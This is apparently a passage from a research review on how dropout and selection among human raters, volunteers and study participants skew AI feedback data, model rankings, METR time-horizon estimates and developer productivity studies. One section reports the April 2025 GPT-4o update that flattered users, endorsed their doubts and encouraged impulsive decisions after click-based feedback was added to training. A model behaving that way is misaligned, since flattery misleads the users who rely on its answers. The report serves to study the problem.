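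Withholding pay until the end of a task raises an ethical problem, because research participants have a right to withdraw without penalty. Benbunan-Fich argues that researchers needn't pay people who quit voluntarily, provided that the pay is fair and the work is accurately described, since paying them would undermine the research and the interests of those who finish. In an oversight pool, withholding pay may also make ratings less careful, because a rater who wants to stop 25 minutes into a 30-minute task but would lose all pay may click through the rest without reading.

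### When the groups lose different people

Zhou and Fishbach were mainly concerned that drop-out can invalidate an experiment. If one version of a task drives away more people than another, or different kinds of people, the groups who finish are no longer alike, and comparing them can show an effect that doesn't exist.

Suppose an organiser wants to know whether graphic examples in training change how raters judge a borderline answer. The organiser randomly assigns 100 people to training with the examples and 100 to training without them. In each group, 50 people would call the answer harmful and 50 would not, and the examples change nobody's mind. But 30 of the 50 who would call it harmful find the examples upsetting and leave, along with 10 of the other 50. Of the 60 who remain, 20 (33%) call the answer harmful, compared with 50% in the group that saw no examples, so the organiser would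 wrongly conclude that graphic examples make people more tolerant.

The problem remains even if the groups end up the same size. If the platform replaces the 40 leavers, and any replacements who leave, with similar people until 100 have finished, the published sample will look balanced, but the rates will still be 33% and 50%. Researchers therefore need to report how many people started in each group as well as how many finished.

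The same problem affects one of the findings on pay. Ritchey and colleagues report that people who earned more per hour scored slightly better in the games, with a correlation of 0.16, and suggest that higher pay may improve accuracy. The correlation covers only the 160 people who finished the games, and by then about 34% of the lower-paid recruits had left, compared with 22% of the higher-paid ones. If skilled players were the most likely to quit badly paid work, the correlation would appear even if pay had no effect on how anyone played. Scores from a few practice rounds would have helped separate the two explanations, and trimming bounds could have shown how much the unequal losses mattered.

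### Return visits

Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021), in *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, studied whether pay brings people back. They paid 359 US workers on Mechanical Turk for a 30-minute set of questionnaires and tests, then invited them to repeat it about six weeks later. The first payment was $0.50, $1 or $2, and the second was one, two or four times the first. The table shows the share who came back.

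| First payment | Second payment the same | Doubled | Quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| $1 | 35% | 38% | 55% |
| $2 | 45% | 43% | 70% |

Attrition therefore ranged from 30% to 82%. In the first session, 96% of people had said they intended to return, but only 42% did.

Both the first payment and the size of the raise predicted who came back. However, the raise multiplied the first payment, so a larger first payment also meant a larger second one. Grouping people by their second payment suggests that it mattered more than the first. Of the people offered $2 to return, 50% returned if they had first earned $0.50, 38% if they had earned $1 and 45% if they had earned $2. These groups had only about 40 people each, so the differences could easily be chance, but there is no sign that a higher first payment by itself made people more likely to return.

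Raising pay for the second session also cost less for each person who completed both. Including pay to those who left, the cost per completer was $3.00 when people earned $0.50 and then $2, and $3.36 when they earned $0.50 both times, because so few of the latter group returned. Both schemes paid less than $3 an hour. Only the best-paid group earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

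The study varied pay but doesn't appear to have assigned it at random. The researchers advertised one combination of payments at a time, every three or four days from January to May, and workers saw both amounts before deciding whether to accept. Workers who accepted $8 for a second session may already have been more likely to keep an appointment than those who accepted $0.50, so the table probably mixes the effect of pay with differences in who applied.

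Pay had no clear effect on quality. Workers passed about 4.5 of the five attention checks on average in each session, whatever they earned. Those who received a higher first payment answered a personality questionnaire more consistently across the two sessions, but the researchers could calculate this only for workers who returned.

Auer and colleagues call the background differences between the original sample and the returners minimal, but the original sample includes the returners, which makes any difference look smaller. Return rates suggest larger differences. Of the 49 Asian participants, 57% came back, compared with 37% of the 250 White participants. Of those with full-time jobs, 47% came back, compared with 30% of those without work. The published figures combine all nine pay groups, so they don't show whether higher pay widened or narrowed these gaps.

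A larger trial on Prolific casts doubt on pay as a general remedy. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits* reports that 1,798 people were offered £6 an hour, £9 an hour, or £9 plus a bonus for completing all five sessions. The researchers separately varied the gap between sessions, which was one, two or four weeks. Pay made no significant difference to retention, but the length of the gap did. When sessions were a week apart, 80% of people completed all of them, compared with 50% when they were four weeks apart.

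Five weekly sessions take four weeks from first to last, while five sessions at four-week gaps take sixteen, so the two groups' retention figures cover different periods. If people left at a steady rate, the weekly group lost about 5.4% of its remaining members each week and the four-weekly group about 4.2%. An organiser who needs five sets of ratings would do better to collect them close together, but these results give no reason to expect that weekly sessions would keep more people over four months.

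The trials may disagree about pay because they tested different ranges. On Mechanical Turk, the lowest-paid group earned $1.11 an hour and the highest-paid $10.27. The lowest rate in the five-session trial was £6, so people who would quit only over very low pay had no reason to leave. That doesn't explain why doubling a rate of $7.25 reduced attrition in the 2023 trial. Its games were dull, people had to install a program to play them, and most of those who dropped out did so during the first task. Higher pay may help people put up with an unpleasant task more than it helps them remember a later appointment. Chance could also have had a large effect on the 2023 result, since the trial had only 225 participants. Its estimate that higher pay multiplied the odds of finishing by 2.5 has a confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.8.

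Experience on Prolific was the strongest personal predictor of who finished all five sessions, and the company now advises researchers to select for it. In *How to maximise retention in longitudinal studies*, a guide published by Prolific, Jones (2026) reports that each additional 1,000 approved submissions was associated with 23% higher odds of finishing. At that rate, if a newcomer has a 50% chance of completing a study, someone with 3,000 approved submissions has a 65% chance. Following the advice would raise retention, but by excluding newcomers. Jones acknowledges that experienced participants are less naive about research. In an oversight pool, they might also be more practised at guessing which answer the organiser wants.

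### Messages during the work

Galaxy Zoo tried to keep volunteers by showing them a message when they seemed about to leave. In *Intervention Strategies for Increasing Engagement in Crowdsourcing*, Segal, Gal and colleagues trained a model on a million earlier classifications to predict whether a volunteer would stop within five minutes. The model used signs such as the length of the volunteer's past visits and the time between classifications. When the predicted chance of leaving passed 50%, a message slid onto the screen for up to 15 seconds.

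The researchers wrote three messages: one to ask people not to stop yet and tell them how helpful they had been, one to point them to the project's discussion forum, and one to reassure them that mistakes didn't matter. In August and September 2015, they randomly divided volunteers into seven groups of about 567. Volunteers in three groups saw one of the messages when the model predicted they would leave, those in another three saw one at a random time, and those in the last group saw none.

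Only the message about being helpful worked, and only at the predicted times. People who saw it at those times made 19.6% more classifications than people who saw it at random times. Messages shown at random times had no significant effect. One of the six combinations of message and timing could have worked by chance, but a second experiment with 1,290 volunteers supports the finding. All three groups that received the message at predicted times contributed more than a group that received no message, and the 50% threshold worked best.

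Volunteers in the successful group spent no more time on the site than those who saw no message, but they worked faster, taking an average of 26 seconds between classifications after the message instead of 33.5. A project that measured success by the number of labels would mistake this faster work for better retention.

Faster work might also be less careful. Galaxy Zoo had no answer key, so Segal and colleagues compared each group's classifications with earlier volunteers' classifications of the same galaxies, and found no significant difference between the groups. This is reasonably reassuring for galaxies, but if people were rating borderline chatbot answers, a hurried rater who picks the usual verdict would score as well on this measure as a careful one.

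The researchers left out 33 very active volunteers because they didn't need encouragement. About three-quarters of the remaining participants were new to the site. In the successful group, contributions rose steadily as people completed more sessions, while no other group showed a significant rise. The researchers attribute this to the model, which predicted departures better for people with a longer record. The message may therefore have had the most effect on people who were already coming back, which would concentrate more of the work among them.

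In 2017 the team tested a system that had learned from earlier trials which of the three messages to send, and when. *Optimizing Interventions via Offline Policy Evaluation* (Segal, Gal and colleagues, 2018) reports that people in the system's group made 69% more contributions than people who received only the message about being helpful. The researchers assigned volunteers at random, but the 69% figure covers only those who received a message and, in the system's group, only those who received at least one of the other two messages.

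That restriction favours the new system. Volunteers could receive at most one message per visit, and about 44% of the new system's messages were of the two other kinds. If the kinds came at random, someone who received one message had a 44% chance of qualifying for the comparison, while someone who received four had a 90% chance. Suppose half of the volunteers who receive messages get one and make 20 classifications, and half get four and make 80. The average is 50 classifications overall but about 60 among those who qualify, roughly 21% higher, even if the messages have no effect. The system also chose its messages according to how people were working, so the size of the distortion is unknown. A fair comparison would include everyone in each group, whether or not they saw a message.

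The experiments also annoyed some volunteers. Galaxy Zoo had announced the trial and let volunteers turn the messages off, but it didn't post a summary of the results until July 2018. In the comments below Zooniverse's *Galaxy Zoo Messaging Experiment* (2018), one volunteer said the project treated its members as laboratory animals and asked why it had taken so long to share the results. Another accused the site of manipulating behaviour. A trial that lasts a few weeks can miss this kind of harm, because people may lose trust and leave long after data collection ends.

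### Does payment spoil the data?

Some researchers worry that pay attracts the wrong people or weakens the motives of the right ones. In *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions*, Wallace, Massachi and colleagues (2025) compared paid and unpaid contributors to Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer-science professors that anyone can edit. In spring 2023, unpaid visitors and paid workers from Prolific edited it at the same time. The visitors' edits were 1.9 times as accurate as the paid workers' for hard-to-find information, and 1.5 times as accurate for information that required knowledge of the field.

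The researchers did not assign pay at random. Visitors to a list of computer-science professors are often students or academics in the field, so they probably knew more than the Prolific workers regardless of pay. To isolate the effect of pay, the site would have to offer it to a random half of its own visitors.

The study also included a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two imaginary tasks. For example, one might be hard, unpaid and take five minutes, while the other is easy, pays $12 an hour and takes fifteen. Because the researchers control the features of each task, they can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Both groups cared about pay, time, interest and helping others. Pay mattered most to the paid workers, while the unpaid visitors cared most about whether a task seemed interesting, ethical and useful to others. The most accurate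 contributors in both groups favoured interesting tasks and tasks that helped people. The choices were hypothetical, so they don't show that an interesting task would keep anyone for longer.

In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) claim that platforms which rely on pay erode people's interest in the work, then have to raise rewards and tighten controls to compensate, until contributors look for shortcuts such as having a language model do the task. Their main experimental evidence is a 1973 study of preschool children who liked to draw. Children who were promised a reward for drawing later drew less in their free time than children who received no reward or an unexpected one, and their drawings were slightly worse.

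The pay trials give this theory little support, since quality didn't fall as pay rose. But they don't refute it either, because workers on Mechanical Turk and Prolific came for money and so had less interest in the task to lose. The theory applies best to volunteers who enjoy the work, begin to receive money for it and then stop receiving it. A volunteer project could test it by paying a random group of its members for three months and then tracking them for another three. Comparing Wikipedia with Mechanical Turk, as Santy and colleagues also do, can't test the theory, because the two sites attract different people to do different work.

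### More people or a different mix

A measure that keeps more people can make a pool less representative. In the earlier pool of 1,000, 18% of the cautious recruits and 40% of the permissive ones stayed, so permissive recruits made up 69% of those who stayed. Suppose the organiser tests two changes on similar pools. A completion bonus raises retention to 20% among cautious recruits and 60% among permissive ones. An option to skip disturbing material raises retention to 30% among cautious recruits and leaves it at 40% among permissive ones.

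| Change | Cautious who stay | Permissive who stay | Overall retention | Permissive share of stayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 29% | 69% |
| Completion bonus | 100 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 40% | 75% |
| Option to skip | 150 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 35% | 57% |

The bonus wins if the organiser counts people, but the option to skip brings the pool closer to the original balance of 50%.

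Real incentives can also affect groups differently. Ritchey and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which higher pay improved the work of participants in India but not in the United States. Retention differed between groups in a non-experimental study, *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific*. Of 331 people, 254 answered a second survey about a year after the first, and women and older people were more likely to do so. Of the 77 who didn't, 69 were no longer active on Prolific, so a better reminder or a larger payment for that survey would probably have reached few of them.

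To test whether a measure changes the mix of people who stay, researchers have to record participants' characteristics or opinions before assigning them to groups, then compare those who stay in each group. The 2023 pay trial asked for demographic details in its final survey, after about a third of participants had left. The museum trial recorded none, and the Mechanical Turk study didn't break its demographic details down by pay. *Testing certain and uncertain incentives on study retention* (2025) comes closer to this design. It randomly assigned 1,615 young adults in the US to a lottery for a $200 gift card, a guaranteed $5 for each survey, or both, and set out to test whether the effect on retention varied between sociodemographic groups. Even this would miss a change in the mix of opinions among people with the same background.

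Sample size is another obstacle. The organiser would need about 290 recruits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the bonus raises retention from 29% to 40%. They would need about 2,600 in each group to have the same chance of detecting that it also raises the permissive share of the stayers from 69% to 75%. The five-session trial on Prolific had about 600 people at each rate of pay.

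## Tests of whether the make-up of the pool changes models and rankings

Almost no study follows a single pool from sign-up to a trained model, so the evidence on whether attrition changes AI systems is indirect. Developers seldom publish the data such a study would need. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that outsiders can learn little about who labels most of the data behind reward models. Researchers have instead taken finished datasets, changed whose judgments they include, and measured how the resulting model or ranking changed. These tests show how much the make-up of a pool can matter, but not how much attrition has mattered in practice, because the datasets rarely record what the people who left would have said.

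### Models that learn their annotators

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) ran an early test of this kind in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* They trained the language model BERT separately on three datasets of examples written by crowdworkers. When the input also identified who wrote each example, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could be due to chance.

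The model could often identify the most prolific authors from their writing alone. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and the model identified that person's questions with a score of 0.8, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. It did worse on MNLI, where the work was spread more evenly, and scored below 0.5 even for the most prolific authors.

The researchers then removed some authors from the training data and tested the model on those authors' examples. For each dataset, they did this with five groups of five authors who had each written few examples. The table compares the model's accuracy on these examples with its accuracy on a random set of the same size.

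| Dataset | Groups on which the model did worse | Range of differences in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5 of 5 | −23 to −12 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 2 of 5 | −10 to +7 points |
| MNLI | 3 of 5 | −5 to +3 points |

Occasional contributors are the closest match in these datasets to people who left early. On OpenBookQA, a model trained mostly on questions from prolific authors did about 17 points worse on questions from occasional contributors. When the researchers instead held out one of the five most prolific authors, the average loss was only 2 points. But each group of occasional contributors had written only about 40 to 130 questions, so the figures for individual groups are imprecise.

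Occasional contributors may also have written harder questions. Geva and colleagues tested this explanation for prolific authors by moving 10% to 30% of an author's examples into the training data. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the author's other examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had done worse on them because it hadn't been trained on that author's examples, not because they were inherently hard. They didn't test this for occasional contributors.

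These annotators wrote sentences, which reveal far more of a person's habits than a choice between two answers does. The results therefore apply best to pools such as OpenAssistant and Aya, whose volunteers wrote prompts and replies. Geva and colleagues recommend testing a model on examples from people who supplied none of its training data, because otherwise it can score well by learning the habits of the few who stayed.

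### Models trained on different groups

In the most direct recent test, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on feedback from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five chatbot answers to prompts about gender and scored each one for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Everyone rated the same number of answers, so no one's ratings could dominate the data.

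The researchers trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and repeated the experiment on seven language models. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback, and models trained on White participants' feedback scored 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants' feedback. Models trained on women's feedback scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's.

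These differences come from replacing one group entirely with another, which attrition rarely does. In the earlier invented pool of 1,000, drop-off and unequal output raised the permissive share of the labels from 50% to 85%, a change equal to 35% of the distance between an all-cautious pool and an all-permissive one. If a model's behaviour changed in proportion, a 5-point difference between the two extremes would become a shift of about 1.8 points. The relationship may not be proportional, and the raters in this study were less divided by group than the invented ones. Raters in the same group often disagreed, and their agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

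The groups also rated partly different answers, because each of the 1,761 answers had only about three raters. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from the answers.

How the researchers combined the ratings mattered too. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority verdict for each answer. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) explains that majority voting can distort a pool's views because it always discards the ratings of people with less popular opinions. In the earlier pool of 1,000, majority voting made the imbalance left by attrition even larger. But Ali and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate this effect, since keeping every rating also left about three times as many labels to train on.

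*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared trained reward models' scores on controversial topics with the opinions of demographic groups. The models matched several groups poorly, and prompting them to favour a particular group's preferences wasn't enough to fix this. The mismatch could come from the raters or from the text on which developers first trained the underlying language models.

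Even a complete and balanced pool of raters can express only the preferences that the available answers allow. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested 21 language models on two scales that political scientists use to compare cultures, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. In English, the models' answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive sides, even when the researchers increased the randomness of the wording. A rater with traditional values who chooses between two secular answers can't indicate what they would have preferred. Keeping such a rater in the pool makes little difference unless the organiser also supplies a wider range of answers.

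### Resampling the PRISM panel

Of the 1,500 people who completed PRISM's survey, 1,396 went on to talk to the models. Even if the other 104 had all preferred the same model, its share of participants' choices would have risen by at most 7 percentage points. The dataset is more useful for showing what a different sample would have chosen than for studying the effect of dropout.

Kirk and colleagues first tested how the ranking of 21 models depends on who rates them. They took 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of neutral, value-laden and controversial conversations, and ranked the models by how often each beat the others. When they drew random samples of 100 people, the samples disagreed so much that preference was spread fairly evenly among the top ten models. A pool that shrinks to 100 people can therefore produce a different winner by chance, even if the people who left were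 no different from those who stayed.

Restricting the sample to one region also changed the ranking. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants from the US, a small Llama 2 model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Chance may explain part of these shifts, because at most 900 of the 1,500 participants came from outside the UK and US samples, and they were spread across several regions. The ranking also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, ranked high in controversial conversations but not in neutral ones, so losing the people who raise controversial subjects could change a ranking even if everyone judged answers in the same way.

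Kirk and colleagues then asked how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They chose one model for a whole population based on a small group's average ratings, and measured how satisfied the population would have been with it. They did this with random groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the representative US sample, and with groups of 100 men, 100 White people and 100 people aged 45 or over.

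For any level of average satisfaction, larger random groups were generally at least as likely as smaller ones to pick a model that reached it. Groups of 100 men chose worse for the US population than representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 White people appeared to choose better for the population as a whole but chose worse for people who weren't White, a harm that a test of average satisfaction would not have shown.

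No model suited everyone. When the four answers on offer included one from the most popular model in the US sample, people chose it at most 45% of the time. Better retention can make the choice of a single model fairer, but it can't remove this disagreement.

This is the closest published analysis to a test of selective attrition in chatbot feedback, although the groups differed by demographics and not by whether their members had stayed. It also selected among finished models instead of training new ones. Training could magnify the differences, because a developer can keep adjusting a model towards the raters' preferences. It could also reduce them if other parts of the training pull all models towards similar behaviour.

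### Chatbot rankings with a few votes missing

The order at the top of a public ranking can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote influenced the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the ranking exactly. Every change they report is therefore real, but the method can miss smaller sets that would also change the leader.

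| Ranking | Who judged | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |

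On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. The two votes recorded its losses to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five. The site also publishes rankings that allow for statistical uncertainty, but on some arenas a model that led such a ranking alone no longer did so after a few votes were deleted.

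These are worst cases, found by deleting the two most influential votes. People who leave don't select votes that way, and deleting two at random would almost never have the same effect. The basketball ranking, which is based on game results rather than votes, was more fragile than most of the chatbot rankings. The fragile rankings all have a narrow gap between the top two. An organiser should treat such a pair as tied, so that it matters little if a few departures change which one comes first.

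Real attrition can do more damage than these deletions in one respect, because all the future votes of a person who leaves are lost. If two models are equally popular overall but one is more popular among people who vote often, that model will lead, and collecting more votes from the same people will make its lead look more certain. The number of votes needed to reverse a ranking doesn't measure this effect because it covers only votes already cast.

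People who stay but stop paying attention can also change a ranking. Huang and colleagues describe another team's case study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged the answers and specialists designed its 80 questions to separate strong models from weak ones. The table only weakly supports the first explanation, since the version judged by an AI was almost as robust. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the top two are less likely to be close than on a site that compares dozens.

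### Human task times and the people who gave up

Attrition can also distort the human standard against which researchers measure AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on software tasks and had AI systems attempt the same ones. For each system, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to how long the tasks took people. METR, a research non-profit, calls the task length at which the curve crosses 50% the system's "time horizon". OpenAI's o3, for example, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

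Kwa and colleagues calculated each task's length only from successful attempts. For HCAST, the set that supplied most of the longer tasks, they used 286 successful attempts out of about 460. The rest include failed and abandoned attempts, as well as those METR discarded for problems such as the use of banned AI tools. Some people lacked the expertise for a task, and some may have been bored or interrupted. The pay scheme rewarded success and speed, which gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or abandon a hard task for one that would pay better.

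Leaving out people who give up usually makes a task look shorter than it is. Suppose four engineers would need 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours to finish a task. METR combines times with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. The geometric mean for all four engineers is 5.7 hours, but it falls to 2.8 hours if the two slowest give up. If the estimated lengths of all long tasks were halved in this way, an AI system that could do half of those tasks would get a time horizon half as long as it should.

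The error therefore makes AI systems look less capable than they are. Kwa and colleagues expect it to be worst on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Only the more capable systems can do those tasks, so the error may also make progress look slower than it is. If every task's length were underestimated by the same factor, the error would change the measured level of capability but not its growth rate.

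The bias could be in the opposite direction on some tasks. If the best engineers abandoned a dull task because they could earn more elsewhere, the slower ones who finished it would make the task look longer. To find out whether this happens, METR would need to bring back a sample of those who quit and pay them a guaranteed fee to finish.

Counting people's failed attempts as failures can make them look less capable than they are. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the human participants in the same way as for AI. They expected around eight hours, because METR paid people for up to eight hours on each task, but the result was about 1.5 hours. They consider this artificially low because many people had stopped for reasons related to pay. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that o3, with a time horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken the human participants.

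METR's later work depended on human attempts in the same way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, ending with Claude Mythos in May 2026. People typically made about four attempts at each task. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, in some cases because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead. In the 2025 study, that share was about 12%.

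Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve than METR's and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicts AI successes better than METR's, but it uses the same human times, so it can't correct for people who gave up.

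Who the human participants are can matter more than how many finish. In a small trial, Kwa and colleagues gave five real problems from METR's software to outside contractors and to the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI systems succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour time horizon means two hours of work for a capable newcomer, which someone who knows the software might finish in less than half an hour.

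### Developers who would not work without AI

People may also avoid a study because of what it might ask them to do. In early 2025 METR ran an experiment in which experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and later reported that selection had made its results unreliable (METR, 2026).

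An increasing share of developers said they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, which made it harder to recruit and keep them. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of these. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

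The second experiment had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first experiment, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Random assignment can't correct for tasks left out of the experiment. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and that AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 20 of 100 hours, or 20%. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to 10 of 80 hours, or 12.5%, even though the remaining eight tasks are assigned at random.

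METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true benefit. A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speed-up of about 20% after trying to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. Its assumptions deliberately favour a large benefit, so the figure indicates how large a speed-up selection could have masked and is not a best guess.

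METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, or fixed tasks so that developers can't choose what to submit. Another option is to assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. That would reduce the selection of tasks but could drive away even more of the developers who rely on AI. Oversight pools that forbid raters to use AI, as OpenAI does with its contractors, face a similar problem. People who now find unaided work slow or tedious may leave first, and the pool's judgments would then come increasingly from the people who use AI least.

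### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed the effect of feedback on a widely used product. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

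OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

A small change in the weight of a signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on clicks gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If clicks have a weight of 20%, the honest answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.66. At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.69 to 0.68, and further training pushes the model towards flattery.

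The results of OpenAI's standard tests of the update before release looked good, but none of the tests measured flattery. The small share of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

The episode shows how strongly a feedback signal can affect a model, but not whether the effect depended on which users gave feedback. Flattering answers might have been preferred even if every user had rated every answer, since most people may enjoy flattery in the moment. Alternatively, the people who give feedback most often might be unusually fond of agreeable answers. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by asking a random sample of users to rate the same pairs of answers and comparing their choices with those of frequent raters.

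The trial with users was a poor safeguard against this kind of bias, because it measured success partly by thumbs-up clicks and patterns of use. If the people who click differ from other users, that difference can affect both the training and the test. A separate random sample would have been a more independent check.

### Copying the labels of under-represented groups

When a pool has lost more of one group than another, a developer can rebalance its labels before training. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, do this by copying labels from the under-represented group. The steps are:

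1. Sort annotators into groups that are likely to judge differently.
2. Divide each group's share of the target population by its share of the annotations to get a weight.
3. Multiply all the weights by the same number, so that the smallest is about 1.
4. Round each weight to a whole number and include that many copies of each label.

Suppose a tweet has labels from six people who rarely see offence and three who often do, and the population is split evenly between the two groups. The weights are 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 and 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so each label from the smaller group appears twice and the tweet has six labels from each group.

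The researchers tested the method by simulation. They began with 3,000 tweets, each with 15 real labels for offensive language and hate speech. From these they created two imaginary types of annotator, one 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than average to see a problem and the other 5 to 30 points more likely. They trained a language model on a balanced set of labels, on two unbalanced sets and on a rebalanced set.

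For offensive language, copying labels worked well on one measure, calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probability matches the share of people who would apply the label. The models trained on unbalanced labels became less well calibrated as the two types of annotator differed more, while the model trained on copied labels stayed close to the one trained on balanced labels. A standard accuracy score, based only on the model's yes-or-no answers, hardly differed between the models, so a developer who checks only that score could miss the effect of an unbalanced pool.

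The method didn't improve results for hate speech on the full set of tweets. Only about 17% of the labels were positive, so the model had less to learn from, and the calibration results were unstable. But copying appeared to help with both kinds of label on tweets that closely divided the original annotators, which are also the cases where it matters most who stays in a pool.

For the pool of 1,000, the method would give permissive labels a weight of 1 and cautious labels a weight of about 5.6, which rounds to 6. Including each of the 3,600 cautious labels six times gives 21,600, against 20,000 permissive ones, so the permissive share falls from 85% to 48%. Using exact weights during training would avoid the small rounding error.

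The extra copies only repeat the views of the 90 cautious people who stayed, on the assumption that the 410 who left would have given similar labels. The simulation couldn't test this assumption because it created the unbalanced data by deleting labels from one type at random, so the missing labels resembled those that remained. If the most cautious people leave first, the pool will still be too permissive after copying.

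Eckman and colleagues also point out that the method reduces bias only if the groups label differently, so sorting the pool of 1,000 by age would help as little as weighting by age did. For attrition, a relevant question at sign-up would give both the groups and the target shares.

### Limits on each contributor and separate models for each group

A cap on the number of labels per person stops a few people from supplying most of them. Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, introduced one because annotators could label as much as they liked in the earlier dataset they built on. They asked 1,000 people to label exactly 20 pairs of comments each, saying whether a moderator should treat the two comments alike. At least ten people labelled each pair. The dataset cost about $4,000, or 20 cents a label, so a cap need not be expensive when the task is short and new recruits need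 little training.

A cap requires no assumptions about the people who left, but it doesn't make up for their absence. In the pool of 1,000, a cap of 40 labels still left the permissive share at 69%. A fixed quota can add to attrition if the organiser discards people who don't complete it. The balanced part of PRISM that Kirk and colleagues used for their rankings left out 150 of the 1,396 people who had talked to the models, though some of the 150 had miscounted their conversations or had technical trouble.

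Lerner and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each group's labels and combined the classifiers' predictions with equal weight. In the pool of 1,000, a model of the cautious people and a model of the permissive people would each count for half of the combined prediction, however many labels each group had supplied. They didn't test whether the cap itself improved a model.

The combined group classifiers predicted the judgments of people in several groups at once better than a single classifier that gave every label equal weight. The researchers suggest that combining them may have reduced the influence of groups with more labels. However, a classifier trained on one group's labels usually predicted that group's judgments no better than other groups' classifiers did. The improvement may therefore come partly from averaging several models, which often cancels out some of their errors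 whether or not the models represent different people.

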